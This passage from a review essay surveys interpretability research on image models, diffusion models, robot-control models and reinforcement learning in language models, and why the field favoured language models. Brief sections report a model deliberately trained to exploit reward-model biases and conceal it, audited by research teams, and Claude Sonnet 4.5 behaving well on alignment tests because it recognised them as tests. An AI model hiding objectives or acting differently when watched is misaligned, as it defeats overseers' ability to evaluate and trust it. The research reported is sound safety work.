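Used alone, the features beat the earlier defence on one of three tests, by one point. Combining the methods helped most on the third test, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 points. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP with autoencoder features without using labels. It reports better accuracy on three datasets with a large CLIP model, though the gains were larger with a smaller model.

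### Image models that never saw a caption

DINOv2, an image model from Meta, learned from photographs alone. Researchers can't label its features by comparing them with captions, which makes it more important that the features themselves are trustworthy. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this by training the same autoencoder several times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They paired up the features from two runs as well as possible and averaged the similarity of each pair:

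*stability* = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*′ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ are the directions of matching features. A standard autoencoder scored 0.54. As a first approximation, the team took this to mean that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are replaced by unrelated ones. The same average could also occur if every feature shifted part of the way. Either way, a researcher who names a feature from one run may not find it in the next.

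To fix this, they require each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with a small deviation allowed. This keeps the autoencoder from learning directions far from anything the model produces. Stability rose to 0.93, and the reconstruction explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% before.

Two runs can agree on the wrong features, so the team made collages of four objects and tested whether the autoencoder had a separate feature for each kind of object. On DINOv2, the restricted version scored 94% and the standard one 81%. This is good evidence that the restricted version recovers real structure, at least when the concepts are as distinct as different gems in a collage. Barez and colleagues list instability among the general failings of sparse autoencoders, so the problem isn't peculiar to images.

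Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used the restricted method to build a dictionary of 32,000 concepts for DINOv2. With only eight concepts allowed to be active per token, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance. The hundreds of active features in CLIP are therefore not a general property of image models. DINOv2 has smaller patches and was trained differently, and the study used a different type of autoencoder, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the gap.

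Some of the concepts have no obvious counterpart in text. For many kinds of object, one of the most important concepts for classification was active everywhere *except* on the object. A "rabbit elsewhere" concept covers the grass around a rabbit and disappears if the rabbit is removed from the picture. The concept therefore depends on the rabbit, although a heat map of it would suggest that the network recognises rabbits by their surroundings. Three other concepts were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

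Fel and colleagues also question whether a concept should be thought of as a direction. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it receives, so its output stays within the region they enclose. For example, a weighted average of 1 and 3 can be 2 but not 10. Steering far in one direction could therefore push a network outside the range where its activations are meaningful, and steering towards a typical example may be safer. The team presents this as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence. Since the argument depends on how attention works, it should apply to language models too.

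### When does an image generator settle the layout?

Problem 7.18 is whether a diffusion model uses different circuits at different noise levels as it turns noise into a picture. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on activations from the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process. They used other vision models to find and outline objects, and labelled each concept with the objects that tended to appear where it was active.

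The active concepts predicted fairly well where each object would appear even before the first step was complete, when the model's output still looked like noise. The team edited these concepts to test whether they had any effect. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple concept in the bottom-right quarter and removed it elsewhere, and the apples appeared in that quarter. To change the style of a picture, they added a concept's vector everywhere.

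| Stage | What edits could change |
|---|---|
| Early | Where objects appear |
| Middle | Style, with the layout already fixed |
| Late | Small details of texture |

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, found a similar division of labour among the blocks of SDXL Turbo, a model that can produce a picture in a single step. They trained autoencoders on four of the blocks. One block mainly affected composition, another added or removed details and objects, and a third changed colour and style. The autoencoders' features also worked, without further training, when the model took four steps, and even in the ordinary SDXL model, which takes many more. After the first few steps, the set of active features changed little from one step to the next.

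On 7.18, one study found that the stages differ, and the other found much the same features throughout. Both can be right. For example, a feature for apples might stay active from start to finish, even if changing it no longer moves the apple once the rest of the picture has formed. The studies also used different models, and Tinaz and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each stage, which makes it hard to follow one feature over time. Together, the studies show that a feature's effect depends on the noise level. Neither traced how one feature produces another, so it is still unknown whether the underlying circuit also changes.

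These methods also changed how researchers approached the other two problems on image generators. An image generator can draw what a feature represents when a researcher switches the feature on, so there is less need for the feature visualisation proposed in 7.16. For 7.17, on style neurons, Surkov and colleagues collected the features that differed between two similar prompts and transferred them from one picture to the other during generation. Autoencoder features allowed finer control than neurons did. Image generators therefore seem to have internal features that control style, but single neurons are not the best place to look for them.

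### Steering a robot arm

A vision-language-action model begins as a model that answers questions about pictures. Developers then train it to control a robot, often using some of its rarest tokens to stand for movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) asked whether concepts such as "slow" survive this training and still affect what the robot does.

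They avoided sparse autoencoders, which need more data than robotics can easily provide, and used an older method for language models. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of fixed vectors:

*output* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

The input *x* determines only the strengths *f*ᵢ. Each vector *w*ᵢ favours certain tokens, so a researcher can list its top tokens and see whether they have something in common. For one vector in the original vision-language model, the top tokens are words for computer mice and keyboards. To steer the robot, the team chose a group of vectors related to "slow" and fixed their strengths at a constant. For example, raising a vector's strength from its normal 0.5 to 10 adds 9.5 times that vector to the output.

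Most of the vocabulary remained after the robot training. Fewer than a quarter of these neurons had switched to predicting movements, and recognisable themes were about as common as before. Movement tokens appeared in every layer but were most common in the last.

In simulation, the team steered the OpenVLA model through ten tasks, with ten attempts at each. The "fast" vectors made the arm move 27.7% further on average than the "slow" ones, and 148.5% further with the best settings. The effect varied widely, and with at least one combination of settings it was close to zero or slightly reversed. An arm that moves further also isn't necessarily doing the task better. A group of "up" vectors had almost no effect in the early layers and nearly its full effect in the late ones.

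The physical tests used a different model, π0-FAST, on a robot arm. The arm put a toy penguin in a basket in one task and a toy seal on a plate in the other. Steering towards "low" produced the lowest paths, and steering towards "slow" produced the smallest movements. Both worked better than adding the word to the instructions. Steering towards "high" or "fast" made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast.

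In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, while the computer recorded what the steered model would have done at each moment. The test shows that steering changes the model's next command, but not that a steered robot would complete the task slowly and safely. The team had also trained the model on unlabelled demonstrations at various heights and speeds. Steering could therefore select a behaviour from the training data, which is easier than producing a new one. Häon and colleagues add that a group of vectors can mix meanings, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change from one model or task to another.

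### Is it enough to name a feature and steer it?

Labeling and steering features arguably provide less understanding than the work on the curve circuit did. A label describes what a feature responds to, and steering shows what happens when someone forces the feature to be active, but neither explains how the network computes it. Olah's team understood the curve detectors well enough to write them by hand, whereas nobody could write CLIP's location heads from a list of place names.

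The objection is correct about what is missing. Problem 7.11 is to reverse-engineer a circuit in CLIP as rigorously as the curve circuit, and no published work seems to have done so. There is also a practical reason to want more than labels. Some of the steering experiments, like those on the Heist agent, pushed activations far outside their normal range, so they may not show what a feature does in ordinary use.

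But the objection applies to some of these results more than others. Gandelsman and colleagues' sum describes the last stage of CLIP's computation, so it gives a partial mechanism as well as a set of names. The interventions also show that the features affect the output. A complete circuit isn't always necessary. Knowing which heads carried information about location was enough to make CLIP rely less on the background.

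Image researchers' reliance on sparse autoencoders is a more serious worry, because they adopted the method widely just as some language researchers were losing confidence in it. According to the summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to initial expectations. The low stability scores on DINOv2 are one reason to be cautious about any label based on a single training run.

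Prisma includes transcoders and works with a program that searches for circuits automatically. In 2026, Chatzoudis and colleagues began testing cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers. CLIP's location heads would be a good place to use these tools, because researchers already know what those heads contribute and could trace their inputs back to earlier heads and MLPs.

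## Did the reinforcement-learning questions move into language models?

Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to make language models' answers more helpful and, by rewarding correct results, to improve their mathematics and programming. One could therefore argue that researchers never neglected the reinforcement-learning category on Nanda's list, because they continued to study its questions in language models.

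Seven of the 22 problems are a natural test because they were about transformers from the start. Four are about language models trained on human ratings (8.11 to 8.14), two are about decision transformers (8.8 and 8.9), and one is about transformers that learn a new task from a history of moves (8.10). Nanda had language models in mind for the wider category too. In *200 COP in MI* he noted that policy-gradient methods interested him most and were the main ones used on modern language models.

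### A first attempt with film reviews

CarperAI had not yet released the model that Nanda wanted people to study in 8.11. EleutherAI's *trlx exploratory analysis* describes a smaller model that a researcher had made by April 2023 using CarperAI's training software. The researcher started with a version of GPT-2 Small that wrote film reviews and trained it to write negative ones. The reward came from a second network that recognised negative reviews, rather than from human raters. A penalty for differing too much from the original model kept the text coherent.

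After the words "This movie was really", the original model was about equally likely to continue with "good" or "bad". After training, "bad" was about 7.5 times as likely. The researcher then made "bad" the more likely continuation in the original model by copying in the outputs of just two attention heads from the trained model's second-to-last layer.

The software trains only the last two layers by default, so the change had to be in or near those layers. The analysis also covers only one prompt. The setup is still close to the toy model of problem 8.14, although it uses GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and Nanda had suggested one or two.

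### What does reward change?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a language model through a whole training run. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on maths problems and rewarded it only when the answer was correct and inside the required tags.

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this purpose because each new one numbers its features arbitrarily. Feature 50 before training has nothing to do with feature 50 in an autoencoder trained afterwards. The team therefore pooled activations from the original model and 12 later checkpoints, trained one autoencoder with 12,288 features on all of them, and then kept it fixed. For each feature *f*, they measured the change in its average activation between the start and the end of training:

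Δ*f* = *ā*(end) − *ā*(start)

A feature whose average rose from 0.2 to 0.5 would have a change of 0.3.

The changes were gradual, and only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in layer 27, the second-to-last layer before the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text.

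This suggested that the model had mostly learned to present its answers differently. To check, the team scored correctness and formatting separately, and added the strengthened features to the original model without further training.

| Model | Correct in any format | Used the answer tags | Correct and in the tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Original with features added | 33.3% | 60.0% | 19.2% |
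| After reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

The score that earned reward more than tripled, while the share of correct answers rose by only about three percentage points. Adding the features reproduced the effect. The confidence intervals are wide, so the small differences between the last two rows mean little.

Reward can also improve the model's mathematics. When the team continued training for another 2,000 steps, the share of answers correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But the model may have been drawing on abilities it already had. In a related maths model, the team found 29 problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The earlier version solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and about 60% of them within four, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

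One group of features, associated with arithmetic, did not fit this account. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but forcing them to be active in the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. They stayed active in the trained model as it worked through a problem, whereas in the original they faded. Du and colleagues think this kind of reasoning depends on a process the model has to sustain, which a fixed vector can't supply.

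The changes may have been larger than they appeared, because the autoencoder left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained and the main measurements come from the last token of the problem, before the model begins its answer. The paper introduces a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create entirely new features, but gives no results from it. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters showed similar formatting features, but experiments that removed features from these models were inconclusive.

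### Reward models and the expectation of reward

Problem 8.13 is to interpret the reward model itself, and there has been little work on it. Smith and Brinkmann wrote a July 2024 post, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), on applying sparse autoencoders to preference models (another name for reward models). A year later, *SAFER* (2025) still described a significant gap, because most autoencoder research concerned models that generate text.

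Others have looked for information about reward inside the language model that receives it. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would eventually answer a problem correctly. The probes needed less than 1% of a layer's activations, which the team called value neurons. A second group of neurons tracked the temporal-difference error, the amount by which expectations change from one step to the next:

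δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *V* is the expected future reward, *r* is any reward at this step, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If a line of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 70%, with no immediate reward and γ = 1, the error is +0.3.

Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off random neurons had little effect. Factual recall was tested for only one of the layers, and those scores changed by less than four points.

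Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those could damage the model for reasons unrelated to reward. Even if the neurons do predict success, that doesn't show that they make the model pursue it, just as a student's knowledge that an exam is going badly need not be why the student wants to pass.

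### Plans and hidden objectives

Problem 8.12 is to find circuits for longer-term planning in a model trained on human ratings. The best-known evidence is from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks rhymes in advance. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The second line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

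This meets two of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning, since the model represents a future word and that representation influences the words before it. It is weaker evidence that the model evaluates its options by their consequences. It also doesn't show that reward contributed to the plan, since human poets choose rhymes in advance and a network could learn to do the same by predicting their text.

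In 2025 Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied objectives by deliberately giving a model a hidden one. They trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, partly with invented documents that described these biases, and to conceal that it did so. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, with methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of behaviour. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed.

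The audit shows that people can uncover a hidden objective when they have enough access. But the experimenters had planted the objective, and the successful teams could search the data used to train it into the model. Identifying the objective is also easier than finding the mechanism that makes the model pursue it.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to Nanda's original setting in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. Because the whole grid was visible, they could calculate the best move from every square.

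A small nonlinear probe, trained to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before the model began to reason, identified about 75% of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, accuracy on the map fell to 60%, while another probe became better at predicting the next move.

The reconstructed maps helped explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the map in its activations had been accurate. Some of these moves could have matched the map by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good. The team also tried activation patching, but changing one layer at a time didn't alter the model's choices. The link between the maps and the moves is therefore still a correlation, unlike in Sokoban, where researchers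 redirected the agent by editing its plan.

In another test, the team placed a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. The Keys and Chests agent behaved similarly, but Langosco and colleagues had designed its training levels and could explain its behaviour from them. Arghal and colleagues could only conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

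### Decision transformers

Joseph Bloom did most of the early work on 8.8. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* explains that decision transformers are appealing because one network can imitate good or bad players, depending on the reward someone requests. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom trained MemoryDT, a three-layer model, to imitate an agent that sees an object and must then walk to whichever of two locations matches it. A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found that the structure of the network's embedding space, where it first represents what the agent sees, reflected the task.

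Progress was slow partly because the models were hard to make. Bloom spent four months on the software for training them, and lost some of that time trying to generate example games with a transformer trained by reinforcement learning before using an existing agent instead. In July 2024, *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* still noted that researchers had fewer tools for decision transformers than for language models.

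*Mining the Diamond Miner* applied circuit analysis to a larger transformer agent that plays Minecraft and found an attention head that encoded the attack action. Switching the head off made little difference, so either other parts of the network could do the same job or the head was less important than it looked.

Nobody seems to have published an explanation of the one-layer shortest-path model in problem 8.9. A commenter on Nanda's post reported that a one-layer decision transformer could learn to control a simulated hopping robot, but the problem also involves explaining how the trained model works.

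### Learning from a history of moves

Problem 8.10 has a better answer than the tracker suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied how Meta's Llama 3 70B learns a simple game within a single prompt. The model chooses left or right to reach one of two states, then chooses again to receive a reward. It often found the best strategy, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

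The team compared the model's choices with three learning rules. Q-learning, which uses temporal-difference errors to update the value of each action, fitted the choices better than a rule that considers only immediate reward or one that repeats earlier choices. They then trained sparse autoencoders and found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Switching off this one feature made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner.

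The idea has theoretical support. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result by Wang and colleagues that, with suitable weights, each layer of a transformer can carry out one round of temporal-difference learning on the experience in its prompt. The result doesn't show whether Llama has such weights.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, reached a different conclusion about their own three-layer transformer. They trained it to output the best next move, given records of exploration in unfamiliar five-by-five grids and branching mazes. In a new grid, it could usually find its way back to the reward after encountering it once.

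If the network were planning a path, it should need its memories of the squares along the way. But it could still choose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to those memories. It also didn't appear to use the value of each square. In the grids, their probes predicted value more accurately when they defined it by straight-line distance to the goal than by the true number of moves. In the branching mazes, the probes could predict value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward.

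Their account is that the network used a different shortcut for each task:

- In the grids, it worked out roughly where the current square and the goal were, calculated the angle between them, and moved in that direction.
- In the mazes, it marked the memories that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward. At a marked location it took the branch towards the reward, and anywhere else it went back towards the entrance.

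The first rule would fail in a grid with walls, and the second works because only six of the 127 locations in the test maze require a turn into a branch. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's choices with three rules, but not with either of these, so a good fit to Q-learning doesn't rule out a shortcut of this kind. Their intervention is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the feature matters, not what the whole calculation is.

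These two studies partly answer 8.10, so it no longer belongs among the problems with no visible result. Neither study uses the algorithm-distillation models that Nanda proposed, and neither network learned its method from rewards. Fang and Rajan trained their network on correct moves, and Demircan and colleagues attribute Llama's ability to its training on text prediction.

### Which questions still need a small agent?

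The argument that the reinforcement-learning questions moved into language models is most convincing for planning and for the effects of reward. Researchers have found a plan in a working language model and compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. This work addresses Nanda's questions in the kind of system he expected to matter. Small convolutional agents may also be a poor guide to large transformers.

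The claim that reinforcement-learning questions moved into language models is less convincing for questions about goals. To tell whether an agent has learned the wrong goal, a researcher needs to know what the agent could see, what training rewarded and what the best action would have been. The language-model experiments usually lack at least one of these.

| Model and task | True state of the task | Reward during training | Best next action |
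|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen solving maths problems | Given in the text | Known for the run studied | Usually unknown |
| GPT-OSS-20B walking through a grid | Known | Not public | Can be calculated |
| Small agent in a maze or Sokoban level | Known | Known | Can be calculated |

Knowing the reward allowed Du and colleagues to distinguish better formatting from better mathematics. It also helped them understand a run in which answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The model had learned to output only the answer to these problems, but it still wrote solutions of normal length for unfamiliar ones. Without the reward rule and a separate set of problems, the shorter answers could have looked like a general collapse in ability.

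A small agent also starts with almost no knowledge, so any goals it has must come from its design and training. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text about people pursuing goals before reinforcement learning begins, so when it walks towards a useless key, the cause could be the reward, the text or the wording of the prompt. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning removes some of this uncertainty, but only for the last stage of its training.

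Language-model research has made little progress on some of Nanda's questions. He was particularly interested in how the policy and the value network affect each other during training. The two had diverged in the CoinRun agent, but Du and colleagues used training methods that have no separate value network, so their experiments couldn't address the question. No one has used a language model to answer question 8.7, on predicting misbehaviour from a network's internals.

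A researcher could fill some of these gaps by training a small transformer from scratch in a grid world with a known reward and following its features as Du and colleagues did. This work would use the methods of language-model research, but it would again study a small agent in a world its designers fully understand.

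## Why did researchers choose language models instead?

Small agents are still the best place to study some of Nanda's questions, so it is odd that so few people used them. Several explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence is what a few prominent researchers wrote about their own choices. This makes it easier to show that a reason existed than how much it mattered.

### Expected relevance

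In the post that introduced the image problems, Nanda explained that he wanted to understand human-level AI well enough to help make it safe, and that he thought language models were far more likely than image classifiers to lead to such AI. He wrote in *200 COP in MI* that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language models. He believed most of the field had turned to them for the same reason.

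He qualified this advice heavily. He wanted the field to have a diverse portfolio of research, called speculation about which architectures would matter "very suspect", and encouraged anyone drawn to image circuits to follow their curiosity. Language models also appealed to him for reasons besides safety. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he wrote that it "offends" him that programs like GPT-3 can speak English when nobody knows how to write such a program by hand.

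According to the same post, most of the field was already focused on language models at the end of 2022. The list therefore didn't cause the shift, though its advice may have reinforced it. Other researchers probably shared Nanda's reasoning, since he knew many of them and was describing their choices as well as his own.

Relevance is a much weaker explanation for the neglect of agents. Nanda thought human-level AI would quite likely involve reinforcement learning, and he called it "pretty obvious" that progress in reverse-engineering it would be important, but he was unsure whether anyone could make progress. Researchers who agreed with him about its importance might have studied reinforcement learning in language models, as some later did, but would have had no reason to ignore the subject.

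### Difficulty

The list has 64 problems with an A rating, the level meant for beginners, and none of them is about image models or reinforcement learning. If newcomers did much of the follow-up, this alone could have led to less work on those two areas.

The two versions of the tracker give different evidence on how much the difficulty ratings mattered. The Coda copy, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows little difference, but it is incomplete. It has names beside 3 of the 64 beginner (A) problems (5%) and 8 of the 235 harder ones (3%) outside the image and reinforcement-learning categories. In the archived Google sheet, beginner problems were about three times as likely as harder ones to have an entry.

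Based on the Google sheet's figures, the lack of beginner (A) problems would account for roughly three or four missing entries. If about a fifth of the forty had been beginner problems, as in the rest of the list, we would expect about twelve entries instead of eight or nine. This assumes that beginners would have found an easy image problem as appealing as an easy sorting task, which nobody has tested.

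Difficulty explains less about why experienced researchers chose language models. The four problems with substantial answers are all rated C or D for difficulty, so hard problems could still attract people able to solve them.

Some of the difficulty comes from reinforcement learning itself. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and whether an action is good depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A multi-step plan may be useless until the agent has learned every step. Nanda therefore advised people to begin with very simple tasks, but warned that some, such as balancing a pole on a cart, might be too simple to teach them anything.

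In Nanda's experience, small language models were easier to interpret than large ones, but the reverse was true of image models. A beginner with one graphics card could therefore make a language project easier by choosing a smaller model, but the same choice might make an image project harder.

Experiments on images are also harder to design. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman says there is little work on models that combine pictures and text because researchers lack good ways to corrupt an image for causal tests. Photographs have no equivalent of swapping one name for another in a sentence, and blanking out part of a picture may remove more than the intended object or create an image unlike anything the model saw in training. Rudman's talk introduced a new method for corrupting images, so this explanation also helped to motivate the work, but Nanda had already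 raised much the same difficulty in his post on image models.

Neglect also caused some of the difficulty. Nanda steered newcomers away from reinforcement learning partly because there was less earlier work to build on. He knew of two main papers that had tried to reverse-engineer such systems. Each new study would have made the next one easier, so a small initial disadvantage could have lasted for years.

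### Tools

Anyone who wanted to study a GPT-style model in 2022 could use TransformerLens, Nanda's library for recording and editing a model's activations. It worked on these models immediately but needed adapting for others. Its developers explain in *Migrating to TransformerLens 3* that older versions required them to fit every new architecture into one standard design. In a Manifund funding request to change this, the applicants wrote that adding each architecture took a lot of reimplementation and checking.

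The main library for image circuits was Lucid, which Olah's team had built for feature visualisation. It depended on the first version of Google's TensorFlow, which was already obsolete, and Nanda told readers not to bother learning it. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, Lucid was last changed on 6 February 2023, less than six weeks after Nanda's series began. The project is now archived.

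There was therefore a gap in tools, but people could work around it. Nanda also linked to Lucent, a version of Lucid for the newer PyTorch software, and to OpenAI Microscope, a website with a picture for every neuron in several image models. He expected work on problem 7.7, the search for families of neurons in late layers, to mostly involve browsing that website. A lack of software can't be the main reason that the problem still has no published answer.

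The image problems give a better test of whether tools mattered. If they did, researchers should have answered a larger share of the problems about transformers than of those about convolutional networks, because they could adapt methods from language models. Four of the five problems about CLIP or vision transformers have at least a partial answer, compared with three of the ten about InceptionV1, ResNets and ConvNeXt. This fits the tools explanation, but it also fits the relevance explanation, since newer systems use transformers and rarely use InceptionV1.

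The same test gives a different result for agents. Two of the three substantial answers concern the maze and Sokoban agents, whose networks are convolutional, so TransformerLens was no help with either. The question about decision transformers, which are much more like language models, has only a partial answer, even though Bloom spent months on software for them. Good tools clearly save time, but a determined team could do the work without them.

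Joseph and colleagues attribute slow progress on image models to a lack of software and trained models. They had a stake in this explanation because they developed an image toolkit, but they also had direct experience of the problem.

It is also unclear whether the software or the interest in language models came first. People build software for research they already want to do, and Nanda wrote TransformerLens for his own field. If more people had been studying image models in 2022, they would probably have replaced Lucid sooner.

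Newer software may help to show whether a lack of tools was the main obstacle. According to *TransformerLens 3.0*, the library supported about two dozen families of models when version 2 came out. Version 3, released in 2026, wraps a model's original code instead of rewriting it. It supports 48 architectures, including LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. If tools were the main obstacle, studies of the newly supported image models should increase quickly, while studies of convolutional agents should not.

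### People and mentoring

Nanda wrote that "very few people" had worked on image circuits, and that Olah and the OpenAI interpretability team had led most of the work. Olah moved to Anthropic, where Nanda later worked under him on language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*. The image work therefore lost its most prominent leader to language models, which was a large loss for such a small field. It is harder to establish how many of the original team made the same move, or whether others would have continued the image work if Olah had stayed.

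Most of today's researchers arrived after that change. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in about five years. New researchers often choose a first project that a mentor can supervise, then build on the skills they learned. Mentors who studied language models would therefore tend to train others to study them, even if nobody discouraged other topics.

Nanda's mentoring is the best-documented case. He supervises researchers (about 60, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*) through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety. That makes him unusually influential in a field of hundreds. In *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, Nanda (2025) opened his suggestions with language models that write out long chains of reasoning, because they seemed important and people understood little about them. ML Anthology's *Nanda,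 Neel* lists 46 publications, starting with five papers from the 2026 ICLR conference, all about language models.

These facts show which problems excited Nanda, but he may have been willing to supervise others. In August 2025 he let applicants choose their own interpretability problem for the entrance task, although he said he would be more excited by problems that matched his interests. He also advised Joseph on Prisma, the image toolkit, which began partly in the MATS community. A student with a good image project could evidently get help. But fewer students would have thought of one if they chose from a list that began with language models.

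Measuring how much mentoring mattered would require knowing what applicants proposed before they were accepted and what they later published. If many planned to study image models or agents and then switched to language models, mentors probably influenced them. If almost nobody proposed such work, applicants had already chosen language models before mentoring began.

### Money and careers

Funders did support some of this research. The maze team thanked two funders of AI safety work, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants, in the post announcing their paper, *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues wrote on behalf of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, covers image models as well as language models. Nanda also pointed readers of the image problems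 to a request for proposals by Olah.

Language-model researchers had to look for money too. They requested "bridge funding" on Manifund for TransformerLens, the field's most useful library. The organisers of the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision sought money on the same site.

These examples show that funders were willing to pay for work on subjects other than language models. They don't show that both subjects had an equal chance of funding, because a list of grants leaves out failed applications and projects for which nobody applied. The share of applications that proposed image or agent work, together with their success rate, would be much better evidence. A low success rate would suggest that funders preferred language-model work, while a low share of applications would suggest that researchers preferred it themselves.

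There is even less evidence about careers. By August 2025, Nanda counted seven former trainees doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. These companies earn much of their money from language models, so experience with those models probably helps applicants. But Joseph's career shows that image work could lead to a similar job. Joseph works on video models at Meta and leads the company's interpretability community. A 2025 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR also selected the Prisma paper as a spotlight.

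One successful career is weak evidence of average prospects. A fair comparison would match papers by year, method and type of institution, then compare their citations, reviewers' scores and authors' next jobs. Counting citations alone would be misleading, because many more later papers might cite a paper on language models. The extra citations would still help its author, even if the paper was no better.

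### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, the team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems that might help make future AI safe, and tests its progress with a "proxy task", a measurable result on today's models.

Nanda and Engels's team used Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their main example. The model behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda and Engels's team noted that this kind of awareness had hardly appeared in any model before 2025. Nobody could have studied it in InceptionV1 or in a maze-navigating agent, which is a good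 argument for using current models when the behaviour is new.

The team requires a more convincing reason to study small models, such as toy models and GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not appear in more advanced systems. The same objection would presumably apply to small game-playing agents, though the post doesn't mention them. The objection also applies to many of the language problems on Nanda's list, which involve models the size of GPT-2 Small or smaller.

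Problem 8.7, predicting the CoinRun failure from the agent's network, would be a good proxy task in one respect, because the prediction would be either right or wrong. But CoinRun is very different from the systems that concern the team, so the team would want a reason to believe that the same method could predict a language model's behaviour.

The recommended schedule could also discourage such projects. The team suggests exploring an idea for about two weeks and dropping it if it shows no signs of progress, though it allows longer for inherently slow work. A student who first had to train an agent and write the software to inspect it might have little to show by then.

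However, the turn came too late to explain most of the gap. The announcement came three years after the list, and even MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism about ambitious reverse-engineering only to mid-2024. Nor did the turn involve everyone, as *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts the number of full-time researchers in pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60. The turn is more likely to discourage work on small agents in future than to have discouraged it in 2023.

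The team also considered whether future AI might differ greatly from language models, but it expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current ones. If they aren't, it says, much existing interpretability research won't transfer well anyway, and researchers should favour topics that have stayed relevant across architectures, such as how networks store more features than they have dimensions. That advice could support more work on image models, since testing whether a finding holds across architectures requires studying several of them.

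### How sensible choices could leave a gap

Each of these reasons could make language models the better choice for an individual researcher without making the field's overall division of effort a good one. Much of the benefit of testing a method on a different kind of network goes to other people who use the method. For instance, the maze experiments affected how promising steering vectors seemed for language models.

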